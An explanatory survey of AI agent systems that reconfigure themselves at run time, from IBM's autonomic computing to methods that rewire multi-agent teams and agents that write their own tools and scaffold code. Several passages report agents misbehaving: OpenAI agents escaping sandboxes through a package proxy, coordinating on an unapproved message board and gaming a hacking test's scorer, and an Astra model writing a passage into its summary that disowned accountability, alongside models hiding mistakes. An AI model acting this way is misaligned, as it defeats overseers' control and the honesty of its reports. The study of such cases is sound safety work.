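# AI systems that reconfigure themselves at run time: predictability, testing and oversight

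## What run-time reconfiguration is

Run-time reconfiguration is a change in the make-up of a computer system while it is running, usually made by the system itself. A web service reconfigures itself when it adds a server because traffic has risen. A group of AI agents does so when it gains a new member halfway through a job, or when one of its members writes a small program and keeps it for later use. An agent here is a language model together with software, called the scaffold, that lets it take actions such as searching files, running code and sending messages. The scaffold supplies the model's instructions, memory and tools, and the logic that determines what happens next.

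*EvoTest* (2025), a paper about agents that reconfigure themselves, notes that most AI agents run with a configuration that people design by hand and do not change after deployment. Engineers can test such an agent and then release it with the same configuration. Tests, proofs and people's understanding of a system all apply to a particular configuration, which a system that reconfigures itself does not keep.

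People build such systems anyway, because working conditions change faster than staff can respond. Ganek and Corbi (2003), in IBM's systems journal, pointed to the unpredictable and highly variable workloads that networks place on computers. Components also fail, often when nobody is there to replace them. Some tasks also need an ability that no designer thought to include. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) describes methods by which a model develops new capabilities during a task when a problem exceeds its current competence.

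### Origins in autonomic computing

The idea is older than language models. In March 2001 Paul Horn, IBM's head of research, proposed autonomic computing, named after the part of the nervous system that governs heart rate and body temperature without conscious attention. That October, IBM released a manifesto warning of a complexity crisis, because applications ran to tens of millions of lines of code and only skilled professionals could install, tune and maintain them. Kephart and Chess (2003) developed the proposal in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, in which administrators would set high-level objectives and the systems would work out how to meet them.

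Kephart and Chess's design pairs a managed element, such as a database, a server or a whole service, with an autonomic manager that runs a loop. The manager monitors the element and its surroundings, analyses its observations, plans a change if one is needed, and executes it. All four phases draw on a shared store of knowledge, so the loop is usually abbreviated MAPE-K. Kephart and Chess illustrate it with an accounting system that installs five new software modules. Minutes later, automatic tests find faulty output in three of them. The system returns to its old version, and a diagnostic component reads the logs, infers which module caused the fault and sends a report to a human developer.

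An early working example is *Rainbow* (Garlan, Cheng and colleagues, 2004), from Carnegie Mellon University. It represented a running system as a graph, with components such as clients and servers as the nodes and the connections between them as the arcs. In one case study, web clients sent requests to groups of servers, and the developer set a maximum response time. Whenever a client waited longer than that, a short strategy first checked the load on the client's server group and added a server if the load was above a threshold. If the load was acceptable but the connection was too slow, the strategy moved the client to a better group. If neither condition held, it did nothing. A change was valid only if the system still satisfied the model's constraints afterwards, for example that every client must connect to exactly one server group.

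### A configuration and the step to the next

Agents built on language models have more parts that can change than a group of web servers has. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey dated October 2026, write the state of an agent at step t as a list of four:

Aₜ = (Θₜ, Mₜ, Tₜ, Wₜ)

Θ is the model parameters, the numbers learned in training. M is memory, including the model's current context. T is tools and skills, that is, the programs and stored procedures the agent can call. W is workflow and routing, meaning which agents exist, in what order they work and where their messages go. A configuration Aₜ is the value of all four at time t, and a reconfiguration is a step from Aₜ to Aₜ₊₁ that changes at least one of them.

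Chen and colleagues break that step into stages. The agent acts, leaves a trace of what it did, and receives feedback on the trace. A proposal mechanism uses the trace and feedback to generate a set of candidate updates, and a selection policy picks one or none of them. An update operator then commits, revises, ignores or quarantines the chosen candidate. These stages recognisably resemble the phases of the IBM loop, but the newer scheme makes explicit that selection has two separate inputs, a score for how useful an update looks and a condition on whether anyone has authorised it. An update that solved one problem therefore still needs authorisation for wider use, even though its success is evidence that it is useful.

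*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the same system differently, into the model and a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. This division makes written instructions a separate component, while the four-part version places them under context or workflow, depending on what they do. The choice between the two matters little as long as instructions are included somewhere. They should be, because Ren and colleagues observe that editing the scaffold alone can substantially change behaviour.

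### A team that handles bug reports

In an invented example, a software company runs a team of three agents on the same language model. One agent, the reader, turns each incoming bug report into a short description with instructions for reproducing the fault. The fixer edits the program. The tester runs the company's tests and either accepts the repair or sends it back. A component called the orchestrator assigns work and may create, remove or reconnect agents.

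A customer reports that exported invoices show the wrong totals. The fixer's first patch corrects the export page but breaks the database code, and its second corrects the database code but breaks the export page. Two failed patches on one report are the orchestrator's trigger, the condition that starts a reconfiguration. The orchestrator replaces the fixer with two agents, one for web pages and one for the database, sends the reader's description to both, and directs both patches to the tester. The database fixer has no tool that can show which stored invoices the fault has damaged, so it writes a forty-line script that recomputes each total and compares it with the stored one. It saves the script in the team's shared tool folder. After the repair passes, the orchestrator removes the two specialists and restores the single fixer, but the script remains in the shared folder.

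Leaving aside the notes that the agents make as they work, the team has passed through four configurations in one morning:

- (Θ, M, T, W), the team as released
- (Θ, M, T, W′), after the split
- (Θ, M, T′, W′), once the script is in the folder
- (Θ, M, T′, W), when the run is over

The last team looks the same as the released team on an organisation chart, but it has one more tool, so when the next bug report arrives it can do something the released team could not.

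### How such changes differ

The split and the script are different kinds of change. The split changed the coordination pattern, or topology (which agents exist, what role each has and who passes information to whom). The script changed functionality, meaning what the system can do with its tools, skills, instructions, code and model. The two kinds usually overlap. Splitting the fixer also meant writing instructions for two new roles, and a new tool has no effect until some agent is set up to call it. The distinction is still useful because a reorganised team can lose or misdirect information even when every agent works as before, while adding a tool can allow the system to take an action it could not take before.

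They also differ in how long they last. The split was a within-run change, which ends with the current task, and the script was a persistent change, which later tasks inherit. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) calls these intra-test-time and inter-test-time evolution. *Learning to Self-Evolve* (2026) similarly separates intra-episode methods, which spend extra computation on a single problem, from inter-episode methods, which carry experience over to new ones. A within-run change does not affect later tasks, but while it lasts the system may have a structure that nobody has tested. Persistent changes can build on one another, which makes safety drift possible, meaning a gradual shift in safety-relevant behaviour. Some systems fall between the two. In *EvoTest*, an agent makes several attempts at the same task, and after each attempt a second agent reads the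 full transcript and revises the first one's entire configuration. These revisions are persistent if each attempt counts as a separate task, but within-run if all the attempts count as one task.

The source of the new configuration matters a great deal for testing. *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Cheng, Eder and colleagues, 2015) describes a controller that transforms one steady-state program into another, taking care not to lose data during the switch. In some designs, the controller picks its target from a collection of configurations that already satisfy the functional requirements. If the collection is small enough, engineers can examine every configuration before release. Rainbow's developers instead fixed the operations (add a server, move a client) but left their number and order to run time, so they have to rely on constraints because they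 cannot inspect each outcome. The bug-report team's split could be of Rainbow's type if the orchestrator has a template for specialists.

Nobody could have listed the script in advance, because its text did not exist until the database fixer wrote it. This is open-ended generation. Ren and colleagues make the same distinction for tools, treating routing among existing tools separately from the creation of new ones. Engineers of conventional software also wanted some of this openness. *Requirements and Assessment of Languages and Frameworks for Adaptation Models* (2018) includes the requirement that a framework let people or programs add, remove and modify the adaptation rules at run time, since developers cannot anticipate everything. A language model can go much further, because it can write the new rule or tool itself.

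Changes also differ in who made them. If the company's engineers move the team to a newer language model overnight, that is a change by developers, and someone presumably planned it and knows the date. The orchestrator's split was the system's own doing, but as designed, since the engineers had given it the power to create agents. The script is harder to classify. Perhaps the engineers gave the fixer write access to the shared folder so that it could store patches, and never considered that it might store tools. In that case the system changed itself without being asked to and without breaking any rule. An authorisation check might not have helped because, as Chen and colleagues point out, passing one shows only that an update complies with the controls that exist at that step, and these may omit things that users or operators require.

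Chen and colleagues discuss a real case that shows how hard it can be to classify changes nobody asked for. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. Along the way, they reached the open internet through a package proxy, a relay they had permission to use for fetching software components. Chen and colleagues call this an adjacent case and decline to treat it as direct evidence that an agent updated its own state. The proxy was already there, and only the agents' use of it changed.

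### Why an ordinary branch does not count

In *A Conceptual Framework for Adaptation* (2012), Bruni, Corradini and colleagues define adaptation as the modification of control data at run time. Control data is the part of a program's data that governs its behaviour, and a component is self-adaptive if it can modify its own. They observe that nearly all software would be self-adaptive if doing different things with different inputs were enough. Their example is a robot programmed to ask for help if an object is too heavy and push it otherwise. Whether switching from pushing to asking is an adaptation depends on whether the designer treats the variable for "too heavy" as control data. *A Taxonomy of Compositional Adaptation*, by McKinley, Sadjadi and colleagues, similarly distinguishes a change in program flow from a recomposition of the software itself.

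By either criterion, the tester in the bug-report team takes an ordinary branch when it sends a bad patch back to the fixer, because that route existed from the start. The split, by contrast, created new routes.

Bruni and colleagues concede that the definition is weak because a designer may in principle declare any set of variables to be control data, from none to every variable in the program. A sensible choice separates the logic that does the job from the logic that alters how the system does it, but the designer is free to choose otherwise. The same group report elsewhere that computer scientists have no agreed concept of adaptation. They attribute the control theorist Lotfi Zadeh's old doubt about a unifying definition to the attempt to cover both outward behaviour and inner mechanism with a single term.

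For agents, the four-part state settles what counts as control data by listing it in advance: parameters, memory, tools and workflow. Language models blur this boundary because the same text can be an input at one moment and an instruction at the next. Chen and colleagues trace the sentence "for this user, choose the fastest option even if it costs more" through several places. On a web page it is an untrusted claim, in an agent's scratchpad a temporary note, in long-term memory a stored preference, and in a workflow policy a rule that can steer many later tasks. The wording never changes, so a log that recorded only new text would miss the sentence's move from one place to another, which is the step that matters.

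Ren and colleagues distinguish configuration from temporary execution state by how long it lasts. Temporary state includes intermediate plans, caches and short-term working memory, which the system normally discards at the end of a task. This rule sensibly excludes the fixer's notes to itself about the invoices. Applied strictly, it would also exclude the splitting of the fixer, which also disappeared when the run ended. That seems too strict for anyone concerned with testing, since a different set of agents was editing the company's code for part of the morning. It is more useful to count any change to the scaffold, however brief, and to leave out text that merely passes through it. Some cases are still doubtful under this definition. An agent that writes itself a plan and then follows it for two hundred steps has arguably given itself new instructions, and two careful engineers could disagree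 about whether to log that as a reconfiguration.

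## Systems that change how their agents work together

Engineers usually describe a coordination pattern as a graph. *Locating and Closing Information Gaps in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) represents each agent as a node with its own subtask. A directed link from agent A to agent B means that B can read A's output. B starts once every agent with a link into it has finished, and its prompt contains the user's request, its subtask and the outputs of those agents.

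The bug-report team, as released, has one link from the reader to the fixer and another from the fixer to the tester, not counting the route by which the tester returns bad patches. Splitting the fixer replaces one agent with two, and two links with four. Other changes of pattern use the same few operations: adding or removing agents, adding or removing links, giving an agent a new role, or changing how much of an output a link carries. Even four agents allow twelve directed links, each present or absent, which makes 4,096 possible patterns before counting changes of role.

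A missing link between agents can lead to a wrong answer even when every agent does its own job well. Gong and colleagues give the example of planning a cross-border trip, where one agent finds a flight with a stop in a third country, another checks the visa rules, and a third writes the itinerary. The flight agent has no link to the visa agent, so the visa agent applies the rules for a direct flight and the itinerary omits a transit visa. Linking every agent to every other would close such gaps, but it also fills prompts with irrelevant text, and a wrong message can lead an agent to abandon a right answer.

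In *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) group common patterns into four classes: layered (work moves forward through stages), centralised (a hub directs the other agents), decentralised (peers coordinate among themselves) and shared message pool (agents post to and read from a common store). They find that these classes tend to fail in different ways. Methods for changing the pattern differ mainly in when they choose the new one. A later choice can draw on more knowledge of the task, but less can be tested beforehand.

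### Choosing before the work starts

One approach is to search for a good pattern once and then keep it. GPTSwarm, from 2024, treats a group of agents as a graph and optimises both the nodes and the links. AFlow, from the same year, searches over workflows built from predefined steps. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), who ran AFlow as a baseline in *MANTA*, say it picks the workflow with the best average result on validation tasks and leaves it unchanged during use. Gong and colleagues instead list AFlow among the methods that choose a pattern for each query. If the first description is right, engineers can test the exact pattern that will run, even though a program designed it.

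A team structure found by automated search can work well only on the kind of task it was searched for. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, AFlow beat a single agent by 20 percentage points on WorkBench, a set of office tasks, but scored 12.2 percent on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-research questions, where the single agent scored 34.4 percent. They also took structures that other search methods had learned on one benchmark and tested them on another. The score for MASS, which tunes prompts and the links between agents together, fell from 46.7 to 0 when moved in one direction and from 70 to 0 in the other. A fall to zero may reflect an incompatible output format as much as a bad team structure, but either way the results on the first benchmark did not predict performance on the second.

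The search does have an advantage in efficiency, because every later task can reuse its result. Huang and colleagues counted the tokens, or word fragments, that each system read and wrote. AFlow used about 132,500 tokens per run on its search and 18,600 on the work itself. Their own method, MANTA, adapts during the task and used about 77,700 each time. They add AFlow's two figures together and conclude that MANTA uses the fewest tokens of the multi-agent systems, but AFlow would use fewer per task if enough tasks shared one search.

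Other methods pick a pattern for each query. DyLAN (2023) adapts which agents take part. G-Designer (2024) generates a set of links to suit the task, and MaAS (2025) selects an architecture based on the task's complexity, as *RepoMAS* (2026) describes it. Gong and colleagues point out that G-Designer and MaAS return whatever the chosen pattern produces, without checking whether the choice helped. It may not have helped on their web-tool tasks, where a team with G-Designer's links scored 0.400 and a plain chain scored 0.422. On questions that combine several documents, G-Designer led by 0.663 to 0.601. Gong and colleagues ran these teams to test their own add-on, so the figures give only a rough ranking.

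### Rebuilding the links at every round

A team's need for information also changes as the work proceeds. Lu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DyTopo*, therefore rebuild all the links at each round. A manager agent announces a goal for the round. Each worker makes one call to its language model and returns a public message for the manager, a private message for other workers, a sentence about what it needs, and a sentence about what it can offer. A small separate model converts each of these last two sentences into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for sentences with similar meanings. For every pair of workers the system then computes

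r(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ

where qᵢ is the embedding of worker i's need and kⱼ that of worker j's offer, both scaled to length one. The score lies between −1 and 1. If it exceeds a threshold, the system opens a link from j to i, with at most three links into any worker. Private messages travel along the open links and reach their recipients in time for the next round. The manager reads the public messages and either stops the work or sets a new goal.

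Lu and colleagues follow a team of AI agents (a researcher, a developer, a tester and a designer) as it writes one function that recognises palindromes and another that builds them. In the first round, the goal is to settle on an approach. The developer's request for an efficient algorithm matches the researcher's offer of candidate algorithms with a score of 0.52, so the researcher's message goes to the developer. In the second round, the goal is to check the code. The tester's request for the implementation matches the developer's offer with a score of 0.77, so the code goes to the tester. By the third round, the tests have passed, the manager's only request is for final formatting, and few links between agents remain.

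In their main experiment, Lu and colleagues tested DyTopo with four language models (MiMo-V2-Flash, GPT-oss-120B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B) on two programming and two mathematics benchmarks. The baselines were a single model call, several workers answering without communicating, workers linked at random, and AgentScope, a framework with a fixed order of communication. DyTopo scored highest in all sixteen combinations of model and benchmark. Its lead over the best baseline ranged from 0.90 to 17.14 percentage points and averaged 6.09, or 6.2 according to the abstract. The mathematics benchmarks have 70 problems each, so the largest lead was twelve problems.

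Most of DyTopo's improvement with Qwen3-8B on HumanEval, the easier programming set, came from having several rounds. Workers who did not communicate solved 47.0 percent of the problems, and five rounds with random links raised that to 80.5 percent. DyTopo reached 89.6 percent, so choosing the links well added about nine points. In a comparison with MiMo-V2-Flash, DyTopo used 9,453 tokens per problem, while AgentScope used 19,520. Much of that difference comes from the manager's ability to stop early, after 2.6 rounds on average, while AgentScope had to run for five.

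The method is sensitive to its threshold. On the harder programming set, with MiMo-V2-Flash, DyTopo scored 49.8 percent at a threshold of 0.3, but 44.8 at 0.2 and 47.4 at 0.4, both below AgentScope's 48.4. The main results for this model match the best scores from trials of different thresholds and numbers of rounds. If Lu and colleagues chose these settings using the same problems they report scores on, the reported lead is somewhat too large.

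The system is harder to predict because a link depends on how two agents happen to phrase a sentence. A rewording can move a score across the threshold and send a message to a different agent. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that misleading descriptions can misroute messages and spread errors. But each round leaves a record of the graph and the sentences that produced it, so an engineer can see afterwards why the tester received the code.

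Related designs give the decision to other components or base it on other signals. *Learning Who Talks to Whom* (2026) describes a scheduler that learns, round by round, which agent should address which, taking their roles into account. *Proxifield* (2026) constructs the links without a central controller. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a method called CARD that adapts the links to changes in the available models, tools and computing resources. Because these changes can occur independently of the task, a different team might handle the same request when a tool is out of service.

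### Repairing a team after reading its trace

DyTopo changes its links whether or not anything has gone wrong, while Huang and colleagues' MANTA changes its pattern only when the trace (the record of the work) contains signs of trouble. Three components built on a language model supervise MANTA's agents, and ordinary code enforces the limits.

The planner reads the task and a playbook of lessons from earlier runs, then chooses a single agent, a star (a coordinator with workers around it), a chain, a debate or a vote, starting with at most five agents. Code expands the plan into a full set of roles and links and checks it for errors. The team then works for one turn, passing along short structured reports with an answer, the evidence, a confidence level and any open issues.

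Next, an auditor examines the trace for faults in the process, such as a tool that keeps failing, an answer that no agent checked, or agreement despite low confidence. It has no access to the correct answer. If it finds a repairable fault of medium or high severity, the planner may propose one revision of at most three operations. Code applies them to a copy of the pattern and rejects the result if, for example, the team would exceed ten agents. The revised team works for one final turn, and the system then votes over the answers from both turns, so a good earlier answer can still win after a bad revision.

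In one worked case, from PlanCraft, agents plan how to craft an item from a stock of ingredients. The planner starts with three agents arranged in a star. After the first turn all three agree, but they are not fully confident and some issues are still open, so the auditor flags premature consensus. The revision connects the worker directly to the verifier, turning the star into a debate where every agent can read every other. On the next turn the agents agree with full confidence, the audit finds no problems, and the answer is correct.

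The successful PlanCraft repair is not typical. Huang and colleagues tested MANTA with the model Gemma 4 31B on 30 questions from each of five benchmarks, running each question three times, for 450 runs in total. The audit recommended a repair in 83 of the 90 BrowseComp runs but in only one of the 90 PlanCraft runs. That run ended in a wrong answer, so the successful repair must come from a different set of runs. An engineer who tested the system only on planning tasks would hardly ever see it reorganise, and might be unprepared for its behaviour on web research.

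MANTA averaged 74.0 percent over the five benchmarks. The best baseline, ADAS, which has a language model propose improved agent systems before use, averaged 68.2 percent. MANTA came first only on BrowseComp and PlanCraft, and on WorkBench it scored 43.3 percent against 66.7 for ADAS. Nearly all of its overall lead comes from BrowseComp. Without that benchmark, MANTA averages 73.3 percent and ADAS 73.1, so the results don't show a broad advantage for reorganising teams during a task.

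Of the 162 repair operations, 68 shrank the team to one agent, which is not what the phrase "self-organising team" suggests. On tasks that are mostly searching, a fixed rule keeps whichever worker made the most search calls, gives it all the evidence the team has collected, and stops using the other workers. Another 44 operations changed a group's pattern, often from a star to a chain. A chain lets exactly one agent carry out an action, which can matter for safety as well as for scores, because in 143 of the 450 runs several agents issued the same state-changing call, such as sending one message twice. Only 15 operations added a single agent, and none added a single link, so the PlanCraft repair was probably a change of group pattern too.

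It is harder to say whether the repairs cause better answers. Without them, the average score over four benchmarks fell from 71.7 to 60.8, but a system that never repairs also does less work, using about 72,000 tokens per run instead of 100,000. Replacing the planner's opening pattern with a fixed star reduced the average more, to 57.5. In a further experiment, Huang and colleagues allowed up to three repairs and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. This procedure favours larger allowances, since a failed task gets another try. As a next step, they propose comparing each repair with an equally long continuation of the same run by the unchanged team.

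A repair to a team lasts only for the current task, but the playbook carries over to later tasks. Every twelve runs, another component rewrites the playbook using only signs of whether the process was clean or faulty. One lesson it recorded was to prefer voting for reasoning tasks without tools. The next planner reads that lesson, so a change made within one run can lead to a persistent one. Of the runs that met the playbook's standard for a clean process, 85.8 percent gave the right answer. The system stored the other 14.2 percent in memory as good examples, even though their answers were wrong.

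### Adding a link on trial

SPLICE, a method Gong and colleagues published in October 2026, tries out a change of pattern and can reject the result. The system first runs the ordinary workflow to the end and stores its answer. A small predictor then estimates the answer's quality, r̂, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the system runs its trials on the answers with the lowest estimates. Another predictor picks the missing link between agents most likely to change the result. The agent at the start of the new link writes a message to supply what the receiver lacks, and the receiver and every agent after it run again.

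The system now has two answers and no answer key. A selector, a language model of modest size, compares the two runs. Its inputs include how much the receiver's output changed, whether the new content came from the message, and whether the change reached the final answer. From these it estimates the probability p₊ that the trial helped and the probability p₋ that it did harm. The system adopts the new answer only if

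p₊(1 − r̂) − p₋r̂ > 0

The rule compares the possible gain from switching to the new answer with the possible loss. Suppose p₊ is 0.5 and p₋ is 0.2. If the original answer has an estimated quality of 0.4, the result is 0.30 − 0.08 = 0.22, and the system takes the new answer. If the estimated quality is 0.8, the result is 0.10 − 0.16 = −0.06, and the system keeps the original.

Gong and colleagues ran the agents on GPT-4o-mini. With trials on half the queries, the score on 230 web-tool requests rose from 0.635 to 0.686, at 1.44 times the cost of the unchanged workflow. On four reasoning and planning benchmarks, the average score rose from 0.665 to 0.703, at 1.25 times the cost. Without retraining, the same selector also raised scores by 0.028 to 0.051 on four newer models, including Kimi-K2.6 and Qwen3.7-Max.

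This experiment includes a version of the control that Huang and colleagues propose. When the system reran the same agents at equal cost, with the selector but without the new link or message, the web-tool score reached 0.667. So roughly three fifths of the gain came from trying again and choosing between the two answers, and the rest from the new link and its message. Without such a control, studies of self-reorganising teams probably overestimate how much reorganising helps.

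Gong and colleagues also tested 28,560 added links, and 20,106 of them left the final answer identical to the last character. On a set of 535 training queries, the links that the system ranked highest improved 70 answers and worsened 45. Adding every missing link at once raised the average web-tool score slightly, but the share of requests that the system served completely fell from 39.6 to 34.4 percent, so some requests that had been served completely no longer were.

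Rejecting a trial restores only the old answer. Gong and colleagues state that it does not undo anything the agents did with their tools during the trial. This was harmless in their tests because a simulated server replayed stored responses, but on a live booking service, a rejected trial could leave a real reservation in place. The researchers name services that write data or carry out transactions as a subject for future work.

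### Coordination nobody designed

In all of these methods, a specific component changes the links. Designers can also let the agents make some of these changes themselves. In its account of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI describes features that let a model delegate work to other agents, which can then communicate with one another. The company turns these features on for a fraction of its training and evaluation samples. In most settings, it intends each agent to stay isolated in a sandbox, a closed environment that restricts what the agent's code can affect.

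The agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated through a shared message board that nobody had approved, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three studied the incident for METR, a research institute that evaluates AI systems, and worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. In a shorter post of the same name, Greenblatt (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents, all in separate sandboxes, used the board between 7 and 13 July. According to METR's figures in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Earlier accounts had described one or two agents.

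Greenblatt reports that within four hours the agents had a way of cheating that worked across the whole hacking test. They then spent several days working together, dividing up the tasks, to make the scoring program accept it. The system was designed for 1,200 agents with no communication between them.

In Liu and colleagues' terms, the board turned isolated agents into a shared message pool. Connecting each of 1,200 agents directly to every other would take about 1.4 million links, but a single place where all of them can read and write has much the same effect. Whether this counts as a reconfiguration is debatable, because the stored settings for who works with whom could stay the same while the flow of messages changed completely. A check of the settings alone would then find nothing wrong. Liu and colleagues diagnose failures by reconstructing the pattern from the messages that agents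 actually exchange, and this method could reveal the change if the monitoring covers the channel they use.

The published counts do not go back to when the message board began. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July. A security monitor had already raised an alert on 27 June, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board. The people on call decided that the evaluation could continue.

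## Systems that change what they can do

The database fixer's script, saved as a tool, gave the bug-report team a new ability. A system can also store a new ability elsewhere, from a sentence in its memory to the numbers inside its language model. The layers below are ordered roughly from the lightest change to the deepest.

| Layer | What the system writes | When the change takes effect | Do later tasks inherit it? | How to undo it |
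|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved memory | Notes on past tasks, facts, preferences | When a later step retrieves the note | Yes, if the note is in long-term storage | Delete the note and whatever the agent derived from it |
| Instructions | Text that the model receives with every request | At the next call to the model | Only if the system saves the new text | Restore the earlier text |
| Skills and tools | Programs and written procedures | When an agent next uses one | Yes, if the system saves it | Remove it and repair anything that depends on it |
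| Scaffold code | The program that builds prompts, routes messages and runs tools | Usually after a restart | Yes, if the new version stays in service | Return to an earlier version of the code |
| Model weights | The numbers that the model learned in training | When the system loads the new weights | Yes, in every agent that runs on them | Reload a saved copy of the old weights |
| Choice of model | A setting that names the model to run | At the next call or restart | Yes, unless the setting covers one task only | Change the setting back, if the old model is still available |

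### Memory and instructions

An agent usually has more notes than fit into a prompt, so a search step picks the few that look most relevant to the task. Suppose the reader in the bug-report team saves a note that customers who complain about totals usually mean invoices. The note has no effect until another report about totals arrives, perhaps weeks later, and tests run before then will miss the effect unless one of them resembles that report. Deleting the note may not fully undo its effect, because the agent may have relied on it when writing other notes. Memory can also affect safety. A coding agent refused far fewer harmful requests once it began to draw on its own memory, according to MEXC News' *Self-Evolving AI Agents Can ‘Unlearn’ Safety, Study Warns*.

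New instructions take effect sooner because the model receives them with every call. Salesforce, which sells software agents, cites Retroformer (2023), a model that learned to adjust the prompts of another agent whose weights stayed fixed. The company recommends keeping all learning outside the model, where people can see, test and undo each change, and where a failed experiment takes seconds instead of days of retraining. This advice suits its products, but Salesforce is right that people can read a changed instruction and restore the old one. It is harder to predict how the model will act on the new instruction.

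On a long task, a model may summarise its progress and continue from the summary because the full record no longer fits into its context. During testing, OpenAI found that an unreleased model of the Astra family, while summarising its work on a coding task, had added a passage about itself that was unrelated to the code. In it, the model declared itself free of the roles of other chatbots and not answerable to corporations or governments. According to OpenAI's account, relayed in Tom's Hardware's *Unreleased OpenAI Astra model added terrifying rogue additional instructions to its remit*, the model then resumed its work, never mentioned the passage, and showed no observable difference in behaviour. In other cases, models wrote instructions into their summaries to conceal mistakes.

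Nobody had built these systems to edit their own instructions. The summary was an ordinary working document, but it became a place for new instructions because the model would read it again. Comparing the stored prompt before and after the task would not reveal such a change.

### Skills and tools

Voyager (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early example of an agent that saves its own skills. It plays the video game Minecraft using the language model GPT-4. It sets itself a task, such as making a pickaxe, and writes a short program to carry it out. The game runs the program and returns any errors, and the model revises its code. When GPT-4, in a separate call, judges that the task is complete, Voyager saves the program in a library, indexed by a description of what it does. On a new task, Voyager retrieves the programs whose descriptions match best, and its new program can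 call them. GPT-4's weights never change, but the agent can reuse its library in a new game world.

A saved program runs the same steps each time, while a model may ignore or misread an instruction. A saved program can also be harder to remove, because deleting a skill that ten later skills call breaks all ten. A faulty skill that passes the completion check spreads its fault to the skills that call it. If the database fixer's script ignored discounts when it recomputed invoice totals, any later tool that relied on it would get discounts wrong too.

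Skills are also the layer that designers most readily leave open to change. *MOSS* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares four self-evolving systems intended for everyday use. All four can write skills, two can also write memory, and one can edit prompts. None can edit the code of its own scaffold.

### Scaffold code, rewritten between rounds of testing

Researchers first let agents rewrite their own scaffolds in small systems that had no outside users. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) gave an agent basic coding tools and had it edit its own source code. They distinguish this from ADAS, in which a fixed agent improves another.

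The agent attempts a set of benchmark tasks, and the system stores the results in an archive. The agent then searches the archive for patterns in earlier versions' mistakes and changes its code to correct them. The new version then attempts the tasks. The blog article *The Self-Modifying Agent Horizon* (tianpan.co, 2026) describes some of the changes. An early version replaced a file editor that overwrote whole files with one that wrote only the differences. By the ninth iteration, the agent had built a tool that finds functions in a large program by parsing its structure. These are sensible, readable improvements that an experienced programmer might make.

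Robeyns and colleagues report that a coding agent that edits itself raised its score from 17 to 53 percent on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. The agent makes its edits after seeing benchmark results, so some of the gain may be particular to those problems. They also found improvements on LiveCodeBench, another set of programming problems, which suggests the method isn't limited to a single benchmark.

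The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, keeps an archive of many versions of a coding agent. It is named after the Gödel machine, an older theoretical design that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are infeasible for real coding agents, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead. An agent generates variants of its own code, and the system runs them on programming tasks and adds the successful ones to the archive. Later variants can start from any archived version, not only the current best.

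In both systems, the code changes between evaluation rounds but stays fixed during a task, so engineers can test the version that will run before anyone relies on it. According to tianpan.co, Live-SWE-agent instead rewrites its scaffold while it is solving a software problem, adding tools when it finds it needs them and discarding approaches that fail. By the end of a task, it may be running code that no earlier test could have covered.

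The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the fact that an agent that gets better at writing code also gets better at rewriting itself. Without manual adjustment, it scores close to zero on tasks outside programming, according to The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving*. In 2026, researchers at Meta, the University of British Columbia and elsewhere tried to remove this dependence with "hyperagents". A hyperagent combines the part that solves tasks and the part that modifies the agent in one editable program, so the modifying part can also rewrite itself.

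The hyperagent started as a task-solver that made a single call to a language model. Its score on the programming benchmark Polyglot rose from 0.084 to 0.267, about the same as the original Darwin Gödel Machine's. Its score for predicting whether an AI conference would accept a paper rose from 0.0 to 0.710, compared with 0.630 for an established fixed method. Its score for designing the rewards used to train a simulated four-legged robot rose from 0.060 to 0.372. Because the starting agent was so simple, the comparison with the fixed method is more informative than the size of the gains.

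Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of the field, finds that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones. The evidence does not yet establish self-improvement that is unrestricted or that reliably accelerates, with each improvement making the next one easier. Repeated rounds of optimisation aren't enough to establish it either. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, says that its model M2.7 improved a model's coding performance by 30 percent over more than 100 rounds of changing code, testing it, and keeping or discarding the change. That figure comes from the company's internal tests, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI model MiniMax M2.7 reportedly helped develop itself*. It could reflect a series of ordinary improvements, with the procedure for finding them no better at the end than at the start.

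### Rewriting a system that people are using

Cai and colleagues built MOSS to bring scaffold rewriting to a deployed system. They argue that changes to text, such as prompts, skills or memory, cannot fix a whole class of faults. If the scaffold sends a message to the wrong place or runs two steps in the wrong order, new instructions cannot correct it, because the model does not make that decision. They add that code changes can achieve anything that text changes can. Code changes also take effect whether or not the model follows its instructions, and they don't become less effective as weeks of notes fill the prompt.

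The test system is OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people use through chat services such as Slack and Discord. A scheduled scan goes through recent conversations, scores them in segments, and adds the weak segments to a batch of failures. Users can also have the assistant flag an answer they are unhappy with. By default, a batch closes at eight segments.

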